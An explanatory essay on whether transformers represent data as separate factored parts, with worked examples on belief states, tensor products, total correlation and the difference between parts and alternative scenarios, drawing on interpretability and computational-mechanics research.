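# Why neural networks may represent the world in parts, and whether a bias toward parts explains abstraction

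## What does it mean for a network to represent the world in parts?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network does some task well. For the language models behind today's chatbots, the main task is prediction. The network receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, each with its own number) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nobody programs a list of what the world contains into such a network. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who co-founded the research group Simplex, describes these systems as grown rather than engineered in an interview with Mahalingam (2025), *Understanding intelligence*. Engineers set the conditions and then let training run.

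People describe the world as objects with attributes, and as events that happen to them. These divisions aren't marked in a stream of tokens or a grid of pixels. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, start from this mismatch and ask how a network could find parts in a stream of tokens, and why it would. They build artificial data in which every token combines symbols from several hidden processes. The network receives each token only as an integer, such as 347, with no sign that it stands for one symbol from the first process and another from the second.

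Researchers don't yet know whether networks favour parts, meaning that they tend to represent the world as separate components even when another representation would work as well or better. They also don't know whether such a tendency would explain abstraction, which roughly means that a network comes to represent what many cases share and leaves out what sets them apart. Even if networks do favour parts, that may not explain abstraction.

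### Reading a network's activity

As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, called its activity. A representation is a pattern in that activity that encodes something about the input. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers (a vector) from layer to layer, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The transformers in Shai and colleagues' main experiments have four layers and a residual stream of 120 numbers, so each token in its context corresponds to a point in a 120-dimensional space. Many contexts give a cloud of points, and most of the evidence about parts concerns the shape of that cloud.

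Next-token training penalizes a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. Paul Riechers, the other founder of Simplex, points out in an interview with Filan, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, that a 2001 result by Cosma Shalizi and Jim Crutchfield implies that anything that predicts the next token as well as possible also predicts the whole future as well as possible. This applies to an ideal predictor, which a trained network only approaches.

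Suppose that a process, the generator, moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state and use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as each token arrives. The list of probabilities is called the belief state, though "belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about minds. The belief state contains all the information in the past tokens that helps predict future ones.

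Researchers mostly use two tools to inspect a network. The first is the linear probe. A researcher picks a quantity whose value is known in every context and fits a weighted sum of the network's activity to it. For Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, the quantity might be whether the top left square is black, white or empty. If the weighted sum matches the known values, the activity contains the information in an easily usable form.

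The second tool is principal component analysis. It finds the direction in which the cloud of points spreads most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. The effective dimension is the number of these directions needed to account for a stated share of the variance, usually 95%. A cloud shaped like a flat sheet has an effective dimension of two, even in a 120-dimensional space. Because the measure counts spread rather than usefulness, it can leave out a direction that matters for prediction but along which the points barely differ.

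### Two machines behind a wall

Shai and colleagues work through a minimal mathematical case with two hidden processes, each of which has two states. In everyday terms, the processes are two machines behind a wall, each on or off. Every minute, each machine either stays as it is or switches, and it clicks only when it switches off. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that staying and switching are equally likely. The observer can't hear the clicks but reads one letter a minute from a printer: A if both machines clicked, B if only the first did, C if only the second did, and D if neither did.

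A machine that has just clicked is certainly off. After one silent minute, it is on with probability 1/2. In the second minute there are four equally likely possibilities: the machine was off and stayed off, was off and switched on, was on and stayed on, or was on and clicked. Silence rules out the last possibility. The machine is now on in two of the remaining three, so the probability rises to 2/3. After three silent minutes it is 3/4.

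Suppose the printer issues A, D, B, D. The first machine last clicked in the third minute, so it has been silent for one minute and the probability that it is on is 1/2. The second last clicked in the first minute, so it has been silent for three minutes and the probability that it is on is 3/4. There are two natural ways to store this information.

A factored representation keeps the two probabilities, 1/2 and 3/4, as beliefs in separate directions of activity. A joint representation keeps one belief over the four combinations: 3/8 that both machines are on, 1/8 that only the first is, 3/8 that only the second is, and 1/8 that neither is. These four numbers must add up to one, so three of them can vary freely, compared with two in the factored form. The gap grows very quickly with more machines. Each machine is a part, or factor, which means a component of the process behind the data that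 has its own hidden state and exists alongside the other components. Parts differ from scenarios, which are rival accounts of what is producing the data, only one of which holds at a time.

In this example the factored form loses no information, because multiplying the two beliefs gives all four joint probabilities. This works because the machines are conditionally independent given the letters so far, meaning that learning the state of one gives no further information about the other. Suppose instead that a single power switch controls both machines, and the observer knows only that the switch is equally likely to be up or down. Then the machines are both on with probability 1/2 and both off with probability 1/2. Each machine is on with probability 1/2, just as it would be if the two were unconnected and all four combinations were equally likely. A factored representation stores only these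 individual probabilities, so it is the same in both cases.

A linear probe can read the probability that the first machine is on from either representation, because that probability is the sum of two of the four joint entries. The probe's success therefore does not reveal which form a network uses. Counting principal components can distinguish the two forms, because the points lie in a flat square in the factored form, while the same beliefs lie on a curved sheet that bends through three dimensions in the joint form. Researchers also check whether the directions that represent one part are perpendicular to those that represent another.

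### Four terms that are easy to confuse

The literature uses several words for what sounds like one idea. They describe different properties, and a network can have one without the others.

| Term | Property | In the case of the two machines |
|---|---|---|
| Factored | Separate directions of activity for separate parts | The belief about each machine has its own direction |
| Disentangled | One direction for each cause of variation | Identical with factored here, but a machine with three settings would need two directions for its belief |
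| Compositional | A rule combines parts into wholes | "The first machine powers the second" and "the second powers the first" use the same pieces in different roles |
| Modular | Separate weights or circuits | One set of weights updates the first belief and another set updates the second |

Researchers use the terms for this idea loosely, especially "disentangled". *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) reports that the field had no agreed definition, and that researchers disagreed even on whether a cause of variation should get one dimension or several. The paper proposes a definition based on transformations. In a small grid world, for example, an object can move sideways, move up and down, or change colour, and each change leaves the other two properties the same. A representation is disentangled, relative to that way of dividing up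 the changes, if it splits into subspaces that each respond to only one kind of change. The paper also shows that some changes can't be separated this way. The result of rotating an object in three dimensions about different axes depends on the order of the rotations, so a representation can't give each axis its own subspace.

Since their subspaces may have any number of dimensions, this definition comes close to "factored", and *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses "disentangled" and "factored" interchangeably. The older, narrower sense of "disentangled", one direction per cause, is more useful for distinguishing the two ideas. They also differ in content, because researchers who study disentangling usually look for where a network encodes the value of an attribute, such as a colour, while a factored representation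 in Shai and colleagues' sense encodes uncertainty about a hidden state.

"Modular" has a second meaning. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) applies it to a code that keeps factors such as colour and shape in independent components, which describes a network's activity, not its weights. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) calls a group of a network's internal variables modular if every combination of values the group can take is compatible with every combination the other variables can take. Neither definition requires separate circuits. A network could use one shared set of weights to update its beliefs about both machines and still represent the two sets of beliefs in perpendicular directions.

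Compositional structure is the most demanding of the four, and the argument over whether networks can have it began long before the transformer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) say that a representation has constituent structure only when its parts are themselves representations, as the word "Mary" is literally a part of the sentence "John loves Mary". A bundle of features doesn't meet this definition. If the features are John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient, the bundle is the same whether John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, or John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features could distinguish the two cases, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the number needed would approach the number of sentences in the language.

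Fodor and Pylyshyn's positive argument rests on what they call systematicity. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same pieces in different places, but it is unexplained if each thought is an unstructured whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a system with constituent structure, but objected that the theory of that structure would then provide the explanation, and the network would only be the machinery implementing it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the critique wrongly assumed network researchers had no interest in structured representations, since several had already tried to build them.

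Factoring addresses little of this dispute. Each component of a factored representation has its own meaning, which is part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. But the representation encodes the beliefs about the two machines separately, without encoding which machine powers which. Separate encoding also doesn't guarantee that a network combines parts correctly. Liang and colleagues gave networks the horizontal and vertical position of a blob as separate inputs and trained them to draw it. For combinations of positions missing from the training data, the networks tended to draw several blobs instead of one.

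### A preference is a stronger claim than a finding

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others for reasons other than their fit to the data. Designers sometimes build one in. Higgins and colleagues cite the convolutional network for images, which applies the same operation at every position and so treats a shape the same way wherever it appears. The standard transformer has no comparable built-in rule about parts, so any bias it has toward them must come from some less obvious feature of the architecture or the training.

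Suppose an experimenter trains a network on the printer's letters and finds the two beliefs in two perpendicular directions. The network has factored, but perhaps only because it was too small to hold the joint form. If it had plenty of spare room, the joint form would have predicted equally well, so something other than fit must have decided between them. That would be a mild bias toward factoring, one that acts as a tie-breaker.

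Shai and colleagues make a stronger claim, the "Factored World Hypothesis", that transformers tend toward separate, perpendicular, low-dimensional subspaces even when a larger representation would be more faithful to the data. Testing it requires data whose parts stay correlated, as with the shared power switch, so that factoring reduces accuracy and the pressure to fit the data would by itself lead to the joint representation. Even then, a bias toward few dimensions of any kind might produce much the same result without a bias toward parts.

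### Parts in the world and parts in the observer

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is a classic source for the idea that complex things come in parts, and that this matters for anyone trying to understand them. Simon argued that complex systems are mostly hierarchies, systems made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, because such systems form faster. He illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 pieces each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, while the other must start the whole watch again whenever the telephone interrupts him. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each piece added, Simon estimated, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch.

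Simon's notion of a nearly decomposable system, in which the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible, is more relevant to networks. His example is a building with good insulation between its rooms and flimsy partitions between the cubicles inside each room. Within hours, each room settles at its own temperature, almost independently of the others. Over days, the rooms even out too, but each affects the next only through its overall temperature. As in this building, division into parts is usually a matter of degree. The two machines with no connection at all are the limiting case, and probably little of the world divides that cleanly.

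The building example also suggests why parts might be connected with abstraction. A coarse description of the building's temperature works because the building is divided into rooms. Once the temperature has evened out within each room, one reading per room describes the whole building, and readings from single cubicles add nothing.

Simon asked whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we fail to observe and understand anything that isn't. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, but did not pursue the question. With an artificial network, an experimenter can investigate further by constructing data that either do or do not divide into parts, then measuring what the network represents.

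## Why would splitting the world into parts help a network predict?

Under one condition, splitting the world into parts, or factoring it, lets a network make exactly the same predictions with far fewer dimensions than a joint representation needs. Factoring can't improve on the best possible predictions, because a joint representation already contains all the information the past gives about the future. Most of the theory is about the condition under which factoring loses no accuracy, and about how much accuracy a predictor loses when that condition fails.

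### A generator as a set of matrices

Shai and colleagues describe a generator by giving each token its own matrix. Each entry is the probability that the generator, starting in one hidden state, emits that token and ends in a particular state. For example, one of the machines behind the wall clicks only when it switches off, and is as likely to switch as to stay. Its two matrices, one for silence and one for a click, fit side by side in a table.

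| State now | Silence, then off | Silence, then on | Click, then off | Click, then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| On | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The belief state is a row of two probabilities, one for off and one for on. After each click or silent minute, the observer multiplies this row by the matching matrix and divides the result by its sum. Just after a click, the belief is (1, 0). A silent minute turns it into (1/2, 1/2), which already adds up to one. A second silent minute gives (1/4, 1/2), which adds up to 3/4, and dividing by 3/4 gives (1/3, 2/3). The 2/3 matches what we found earlier by listing the four possibilities.

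The sum is the probability of silence that the observer should have expected before the second silent minute. With the belief (1/2, 1/2), that probability is 3/4, because a machine that is equally likely to be on or off has one chance in four of clicking. So a single multiplication gives both the prediction for a token and, after dividing by the sum, the new belief.

Shai and colleagues state that any distribution over sequences can take this form. This is a weak claim, because the generator is allowed a separate hidden state for every possible history. They also allow a more general version in which the entries of the vector need not be probabilities. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate the Bloch Walk, one of the processes in their experiments, but the general version can describe it with three numbers. The update rule and the counting of dimensions below are the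 same in both versions.

### Evidence that networks carry belief states

An ideal predictor needs the information in the belief state, but that doesn't determine how a trained network stores it. The first direct evidence came from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point, and for Mess3 the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory therefore predicted a specific shape before anyone looked inside the network.

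The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The researchers fitted a linear map from the final layer's activity to the correct belief in each context, and the fitted points closely resembled the predicted fractal. The match was poor early in training and improved gradually. As a control, they shuffled which context belonged to which point in the fractal. The linear map then sent every context to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure does not produce fractals by itself.

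Shai, Marzen and colleagues also drew the stronger conclusion that a transformer keeps distinctions that don't matter for the next token. They explain the idea with a process that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know the position in the cycle should expect 0 and 1 equally, and so should one who knows the random bit comes next. But only the second observer knows that the token after that will be 0. An ideal predictor has to distinguish these two beliefs even though they give the same next-token prediction.

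The Mess3 result can't test this stronger conclusion, because in Mess3 the next-token probabilities completely determine the belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that this is also true of all the generators in their later experiments. A network that encoded only its next-token probabilities would therefore also contain the fractal. The 2024 post mentions, but doesn't present, other experiments in which beliefs with equal next-token predictions were spread over earlier layers and hard to find in the last one. The Mess3 result also doesn't show whether the network updates its belief by the correct rule. It supports only the narrower conclusion that a small transformer stored the belief state, for a simple process, in a form that a linear map can read.

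### Why separate beliefs stay separate

With two machines, each letter from the printer needs a matrix over four combined states. The letter B means that only the first machine clicked. The observer finds the probability of any combined move under B by multiplying the click matrix's entry for the first machine's move by the silence matrix's entry for the second machine's move. Doing this for all sixteen combined moves gives a four-by-four matrix. This operation is called a tensor product and written ⊗, so the matrix for B is click ⊗ silence.

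Shai and colleagues define conditional independence in these terms. A generator has conditionally independent parts if the matrix of every token is a tensor product of smaller matrices, one for each part. The joint belief can be a tensor product too, when the probability of each combined state is just the product of the separate probabilities. If the belief starts in that form, one line of algebra shows that it stays there. Writing b₁ and b₂ for the two beliefs, and T₁ and T₂ for the matrices that belong to the observed token:

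(b₁ ⊗ b₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = (b₁T₁) ⊗ (b₂T₂)

The right-hand side is again a product, with one factor for each machine. Its sum is the product of the two separate sums, so the observer can also do the division machine by machine.

In the earlier example, after the printer issued A, D, B, D, the observer believed the first machine was on with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 3/4. Suppose another D arrives, meaning that neither machine clicked. The probability that the first machine is on rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability for the second rises from 3/4 to 4/5. Neither calculation uses the observer's belief about the other machine. The observer had given the D a probability of 15/32, which is the 3/4 chance that the first machine would be silent times the 5/8 chance that the second would be. An observer using the full four-by-four matrix would get the same answers with much more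 arithmetic.

The algebra assumes that the first belief is a product. Shai and colleagues argue that if it isn't, beliefs generally move toward products as tokens arrive, because each update of this kind tends to shrink any initial correlation.

### Counting the dimensions

A belief over three states has two free numbers, so five separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint belief over all five parts covers 3⁵ = 243 combinations and needs 242 dimensions. These are the sizes in Shai and colleagues' main experiments, where three of the five parts are copies of Mess3 and two are Bloch Walks. In general, for N parts with d₁, d₂, …, d_N states, the joint form needs (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions, and the factored form needs the sum of (dₙ − 1). With 20 three-state parts, the joint form needs about 3.5 billion dimensions and the factored form needs 40.

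As with the two machines, the joint form adds no information if the belief is a product. Ten numbers then determine all 243 probabilities, but the joint beliefs lie on a curved surface that spans all 242 dimensions.

Shai and colleagues suggest that the saving puts extreme pressure on the largest language models to factor, since no joint representation of the world could fit in a residual stream of finite width. A full joint representation over many parts certainly wouldn't fit, but that doesn't mean the model will use the parts a person would name or track all of them. A network short of space could also drop whatever matters least for prediction, or keep a rough summary that isn't divided into parts.

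### Parts may influence one another

Conditional independence still allows one part to influence another. Suppose the second machine switches more often in minutes when the first one clicks. The letter shows whether the first machine clicked, so the observer knows which version of the second machine's matrices to apply. Each letter's matrix is still a tensor product, and the beliefs about the two machines stay separate. Shai and colleagues extend this to chains in which every part depends on the outputs of all the parts before it. More generally, the same approach works for any network of one-way influences without loops.

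The joint belief stays a product only if the influence passes through something the observer sees. If the second machine instead switches more often while the first one is on, the observer doesn't know which version of the matrices applies, because the letters are only indirect evidence of the first machine's state. Evidence about one machine is then also evidence about the other, so the joint belief is no longer a product.

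Parts can even be correlated in the long run without spoiling the factored form. In the first variant, depending on the rates at which the second machine switches on and off, someone who looked at the two machines at random moments, without reading the letters, might find that their states tend to go together. The correlation matters to a predictor only if it remains after the predictor has taken the letters into account. (An observer who starts from these long-run frequencies does begin with a correlated belief. Shai and colleagues avoid the problem in their worked example by choosing a starting belief that is a product.)

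### When a token ties the parts together

A small example shows how factoring can go wrong. A device tosses two fair coins, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and emits the pair as a single token. The four possible pairs are equally likely. Half the time, noise replaces the token with one of the four chosen at random, and the observer can't tell when this happens.

The observer sees "11". If the hidden pair really is 11, the device emits this token with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.625. If the hidden pair is any of the other three, only noise can produce the token, and it does so with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125. The four pairs were equally likely beforehand and these four numbers add up to one, so they are also the observer's new beliefs. Each coin therefore shows heads with probability 0.625 + 0.125 = 0.75. A factored representation keeps only these two probabilities, one for each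 coin, and multiplying them gives the third column of the table.

| Hidden pair | Correct belief | Product of separate beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | +0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 |
| 01 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 |
| 00 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | +0.0625 |

The coins landed independently, but seeing the token makes the observer's beliefs about them dependent. If the observer learns that the first coin shows tails, the token must have been noise, and the probability of heads on the second coin falls from 0.75 back to 0.5. If the first coin shows heads, the token was probably genuine, and the probability of heads on the second coin rises to 5/6. The factored form leaves out the possibility that both digits are wrong for the same reason.

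The matrix for "11" is now a sum of several tensor products, one for a genuine token and the rest for noise, and such a sum isn't generally a tensor product itself. The last column of the table shows the missing number, 0.0625, which is added when the coins agree and subtracted when they differ. As with the shared power switch, the separate probabilities aren't enough to recover this number.

The usual measure of the loss is relative entropy, the average extra penalty, in bits, for using one set of probabilities when another is correct. For each pair, the observer divides the correct probability by the probability the product gives, takes the base-2 logarithm, and multiplies it by the correct probability. Adding the results gives 0.095 − 0.146 + 0.125, or about 0.074 bits. Shai and colleagues use the term "total correlation" for the relative entropy between a joint belief and the product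 of its separate beliefs, which for two parts equals their mutual information. They also show that no other product would come closer by this measure, so 0.074 bits is the least that any factored belief could lose in this case.

Total correlation measures the information a factored belief loses about the hidden states, while training penalizes errors in predicting tokens, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose the coins stay as they fell and the device emits a second token. The correct probability that this token is again "11" is 0.4375, and the factored belief gives 0.406. Averaged over the four possible tokens, the extra penalty is only about 0.013 bits. If the device tosses the coins again before each token, the penalty is zero, because the old pair doesn't affect later tokens. Training may therefore do little to move a network away from a factored form, even when the parts are clearly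 correlated.

Shai and colleagues point out that a random joint belief would almost never be an exact product, and that most update rules create correlations even where there were none. We should therefore expect real data to meet the condition approximately at best, like the rooms in Simon's building, whose walls leak a little heat. In that case, the theory predicts a trade-off between using fewer dimensions and predicting accurately. Shai and colleagues test this by adding noise to their training data that makes the condition only approximate.

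### Taking a whole apart

So far we have built a generator from known parts, but someone who wants to understand an existing system has to find its parts. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for transducers, which are generators that also receive inputs. A transducer's matrix depends on both its input and its output. When one transducer feeds another, the combined system's matrix is the tensor product of their matrices, as with the two machines.

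To reverse the process, Boyd and colleagues test whether a set of variables forms a module by measuring how much the past still reveals about the set's future once its present hidden state and all its future inputs are known. If the past reveals nothing more, the hidden state holds all the memory the module needs, and the variables form a module driven by those inputs. The procedure looks for the smallest set that passes this test, provided that the remaining variables still form a working generator. It removes that set and repeats the search on the remaining variables until no more sets can be removed.

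The running example is a solar-powered rover on Mars. The observed variables include commands to the motors and heater, camera images, light levels, outside temperature, and readings of battery voltage and internal temperature. The hidden variables are the rover's position, the weather, the battery's charge and the true internal temperature. The procedure first separates out the camera and the rover's position together, since the motor commands affect the images only by moving the rover. It can't separate the battery from the internal temperature, because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature and the heater runs on the battery, so these two form one module. The weather, which the rover doesn't affect, is another module.

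Once the rover's world is split into modules, a planner can leave some of them out. On a clear day with power to spare, if the only goal is to reach a destination, the planner can drop every module except navigation. At night the rover stands still and has to keep warm, so the planner can drop navigation but must keep the weather module and the joint module for power and temperature.

A second version of the test works without access to the hidden variables. It checks whether a module's past outputs help predict its future inputs better than its past inputs alone do. In a system without feedback, they shouldn't. If they do, the supposed input probably depends on the supposed output, and the arrow between them points the wrong way.

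The rover is a thought experiment, and Boyd and colleagues tested neither procedure on data. Both procedures need the probabilities of long histories, which are often impossible to compute in practice, and neither allows for feedback. A more basic limit for explaining what networks do is that the method starts with the camera, the battery and the thermometer already listed as separate variables, while a network that receives token 347 has no such list. Boyd and colleagues say their method sorts several given processes by their dependencies and does not split one undivided process into parts. They also note that the smallest removable set may not be unique, so two runs on the same system can end with different modules.

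### A division always exists

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) remove the restriction on feedback in *Beliefs in Feedback*. They consider two agents, meaning two transducers that each take the other's output as input, and an observer who sees all the signals between them. By the reasoning above, a belief that starts as a product should then remain one, even though influence runs both ways. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that it does, and that the matrix for the whole loop is a tensor product.

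In a loop, the factored form needs a few extra dimensions because one of the agents must store the last signal from one step to the next, along with its own hidden state. Suppose each agent has three hidden states and the stored signal has three possible values. The joint belief then covers 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations and needs 26 dimensions. In factored form, one agent needs two dimensions and the other, with its nine combinations of state and signal, needs eight, for a total of ten.

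Their most general theorem is that any process with two observed variables can be described as two agents in such a loop. The proof uses the fact that, at each step, the probability of the two variables given the past equals the probability of the first given the past, times the probability of the second given the first and the past. One agent produces the first variable according to the first of these probabilities, and the other produces the second variable according to the second. Each agent uses only what has already happened, so each can be a transducer.

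This result is broader than one might want, because it sets no limit on how much each agent has to remember. For example, two thermometers might give noisy readings of one hidden temperature. The natural description tracks that temperature once. In the theorem's construction, each agent has to predict its own thermometer's reading from the past readings of both, so both agents end up tracking the same temperature. This factorisation into two agents is valid but larger than the description without parts.

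A process can also have good and bad factorisations at the same time, and the printer is an example. Each letter gives the answers to two yes-or-no questions. If the questions are whether the first machine clicked and whether the second did, each agent needs to track only one machine. But the same four letters also give the answers to a different pair of questions, first whether exactly one machine clicked and then whether the first machine clicked. The theorem applies to this pair too. The chance that exactly one machine clicks depends on how long both have been silent, so the first agent now has to track both machines, and so does the second. The first pair is better only because its agents are smaller, since nothing in the letters marks either pair as the right one.

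Ehrlich and colleagues likewise say that a system can always be read as interacting agents, and that whether this reading is useful depends on how complex the agents are. Even for a fixed pair of agents, they list four equivalent presentations, which differ in which agent moves first and which signals the observer groups together. They leave open which factorisation a transformer would favour when several are available.

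The saving also depends on what the observer sees. Suppose the printer uses one letter for both B and C, so the observer can tell that exactly one machine clicked but not which one. After an A, then a D, then this new letter, there are three equally likely possibilities: both machines are off, only the first is on, or only the second is on. Each machine is on with probability 1/3, so treating them as independent would give a probability of 1/9 that both are on, even though that can't happen. The total correlation is about 0.25 bits, more than three times the loss in the coin example, although there is no noise. The observer receives less information but needs more dimensions to predict well. Ehrlich and colleagues construct a loop in which an observer who sees both agents needs 8 dimensions, while one who sees only one of them needs about 22.

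Every process of this kind has a factorisation, so the existence of one is not evidence about the world or about a network. The theory can be tested only when the process has parts that are small compared with the joint description, and when the researcher specifies those parts before looking at the network's activity. Artificial data make this possible, because whoever builds the generator knows its parts. Nobody has a list of the parts of natural text, and a researcher who looked for a division into parts could always find one.

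## How do alternative scenarios differ from parts?

So far the observer has known which machines are behind the wall and has been unsure only about their states. Someone reading the opening words of a document is also unsure which source is producing them. The words might come from a forum post, an encyclopedia article or a computer program, but only from one of these. In an overview of its research, Simplex describes the training data of language models as the result of first picking one source, such as Reddit, Wikipedia or Python code, and then having that source generate the whole sample.

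Each source is a scenario. A good predictor has to track every part, but it only has to identify which scenario holds and can then discard the others.

### A weight for each scenario

Suppose the wall hides a single device, and this time the observer can hear it. It may be one of the machines from before, which click only when they switch off. Or it may be a random clicker, which clicks with probability 1/4 every minute regardless of what it did earlier. Both average one click every four minutes in the long run, so the observer can't tell them apart by counting clicks.

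There are three hidden states: the machine is off, the machine is on, or the device is the random clicker. The matrix for a silent minute looks like this.

| State now | Machine off next | Machine on next | Random clicker next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine off | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Machine on | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Random clicker | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

The zeros in the last row and the last column mean that the machine never turns into a random clicker, and a random clicker never turns into the machine. The matrix for a click has zeros in the same places. Both matrices are block-diagonal, meaning they consist of separate blocks along the diagonal with zeros everywhere else. Combining two parts means taking the tensor product of their matrices, whereas combining two scenarios means placing their matrices along the diagonal as separate blocks.

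The observer's belief is now a row of three probabilities. It contains a weight for each scenario, which is the probability that the scenario holds (and has nothing to do with the adjustable weights of a network), and a belief about the hidden state within each scenario. Because of the zeros, the observer can update the belief within each scenario as if that scenario were certain. The weights follow Bayes' rule. If scenario k has weight wₖ and gave probability pₖ to the token that arrived, then

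new wₖ = wₖpₖ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

Suppose the observer has just heard a click and gives the two scenarios equal weight. If the device is the machine, it must now be off. The observer then hears nothing for two minutes and one click in each of the next two.

| Minute | Sound | Probability under the machine | Probability under the random clicker | New weight of the machine | If it is the machine, probability that it is on |
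|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | Silence | 1 | 3/4 | 4/7 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Silence | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/7 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Click | 1/3 | 1/4 | 16/25 | 0 |
| 4 | Click | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | |

In the first minute, the machine's weight becomes 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and the random clicker's becomes 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Dividing both by their sum, 7/8, gives 4/7 and 3/7. The second silence doesn't change the weights, because it was equally likely under both scenarios, but it does change the belief about the machine's state. The last click rules the machine out, since a machine that has just switched off can't switch off again a minute later.

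The same calculation is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of the two weights. Each sound multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the sound's probabilities under the two scenarios. The odds on the machine start at 1, rise to 4/3, stay there, rise to 16/9 and then drop to zero. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so until one scenario is ruled out, the observer only has to keep a running total of the evidence.

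### Adding dimensions instead of multiplying them

The number of hidden states adds across scenarios but multiplies across parts. Two scenarios with three states each have 3 + 3 = 6 states in total. If the same two processes ran together as parts, they would have 3 × 3 = 9 combined states. A belief over the two scenarios needs five dimensions, one for their relative weight and two for the belief within each scenario.

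| Dimensions needed | Two three-state processes | Five three-state processes |
|---|---|---|
| As scenarios | 5 | 14 |
| As parts, joint | 8 | 242 |
| As parts, factored | 4 | 10 |

Real data could easily have both alternative scenarios and parts. Suppose there are two scenarios, each with five three-state parts. Each scenario has 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, so a joint distribution over both scenarios covers 486 combinations and needs 485 numbers, because the probabilities sum to one. If the parts are conditionally independent within each scenario, a factored distribution needs 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 numbers. One gives the scenarios' weights, and each scenario needs ten more, two for each part.

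Alternative scenarios and parts should also look different in a network's activity. After the second silence in the example, the entry for "the machine is on" is 8/21, which is the scenario's weight (4/7) times the belief within that scenario (2/3). If a network stores the belief in this form, all the entries for a scenario shrink together as its weight falls. The directions for a rejected scenario should therefore show almost no activity, while the directions for coexisting parts can all be active at once. A linear probe would have trouble recovering the 2/3 itself, because that requires dividing one stored number by another.

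The distinction between parts and scenarios isn't absolute. The states of a single machine also exclude one another, but a scenario lasts for the whole sequence. If someone occasionally swapped the machine for the random clicker, some of the zeros in the matrix would become small positive numbers, and the scenarios would just be hidden states that rarely change.

A choice of scenario can also have parts. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) describes how a reader of a text gradually settles its language, genre, author and attitude. French and German are alternatives, but a text has both a language and a genre. Ten languages, ten genres and ten attitudes make 1,000 combinations, and a predictor that treats each combination as a separate scenario needs 999 numbers for the weights alone. If the text gives independent evidence about the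 three choices, the predictor needs only 3 × 9 = 27.

### Why an unknown scenario ties the parts together

Suppose the two machines behind the wall run in a factory that has busy days and quiet days. Each machine is on with probability 0.9 on a busy day and 0.1 on a quiet day, in both cases independently of the other. An observer who thinks the two kinds of day are equally likely should give each machine a probability of 0.5 of being on. But the probability that both are on is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41; if the machines were independent overall, it would be 0.25. Learning that the first machine is on makes a busy day more likely, which raises the probability that the second is on from 0.5 to 0.82.

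For two scenarios with weights w and 1 − w, the excess over independence is

w × (1 − w) × (change in the first probability) × (change in the second probability)

where each change is the difference between the two scenarios. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. The excess disappears when the observer knows the scenario, or when one of the machines behaves the same way in both. The shared power switch from earlier is the extreme case, where the switch decides everything and the excess is 0.25.

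The noisy token in the two-coin example fits the same formula. The token is either genuine or noise, and after seeing "11" the observer should think these two scenarios equally likely. Each coin shows heads with probability 1 if the token is genuine and 1/2 if it is noise. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, which is the amount missing from the factored belief. An observer who kept the two scenarios apart could store a separate belief about each coin within each scenario without losing any information.

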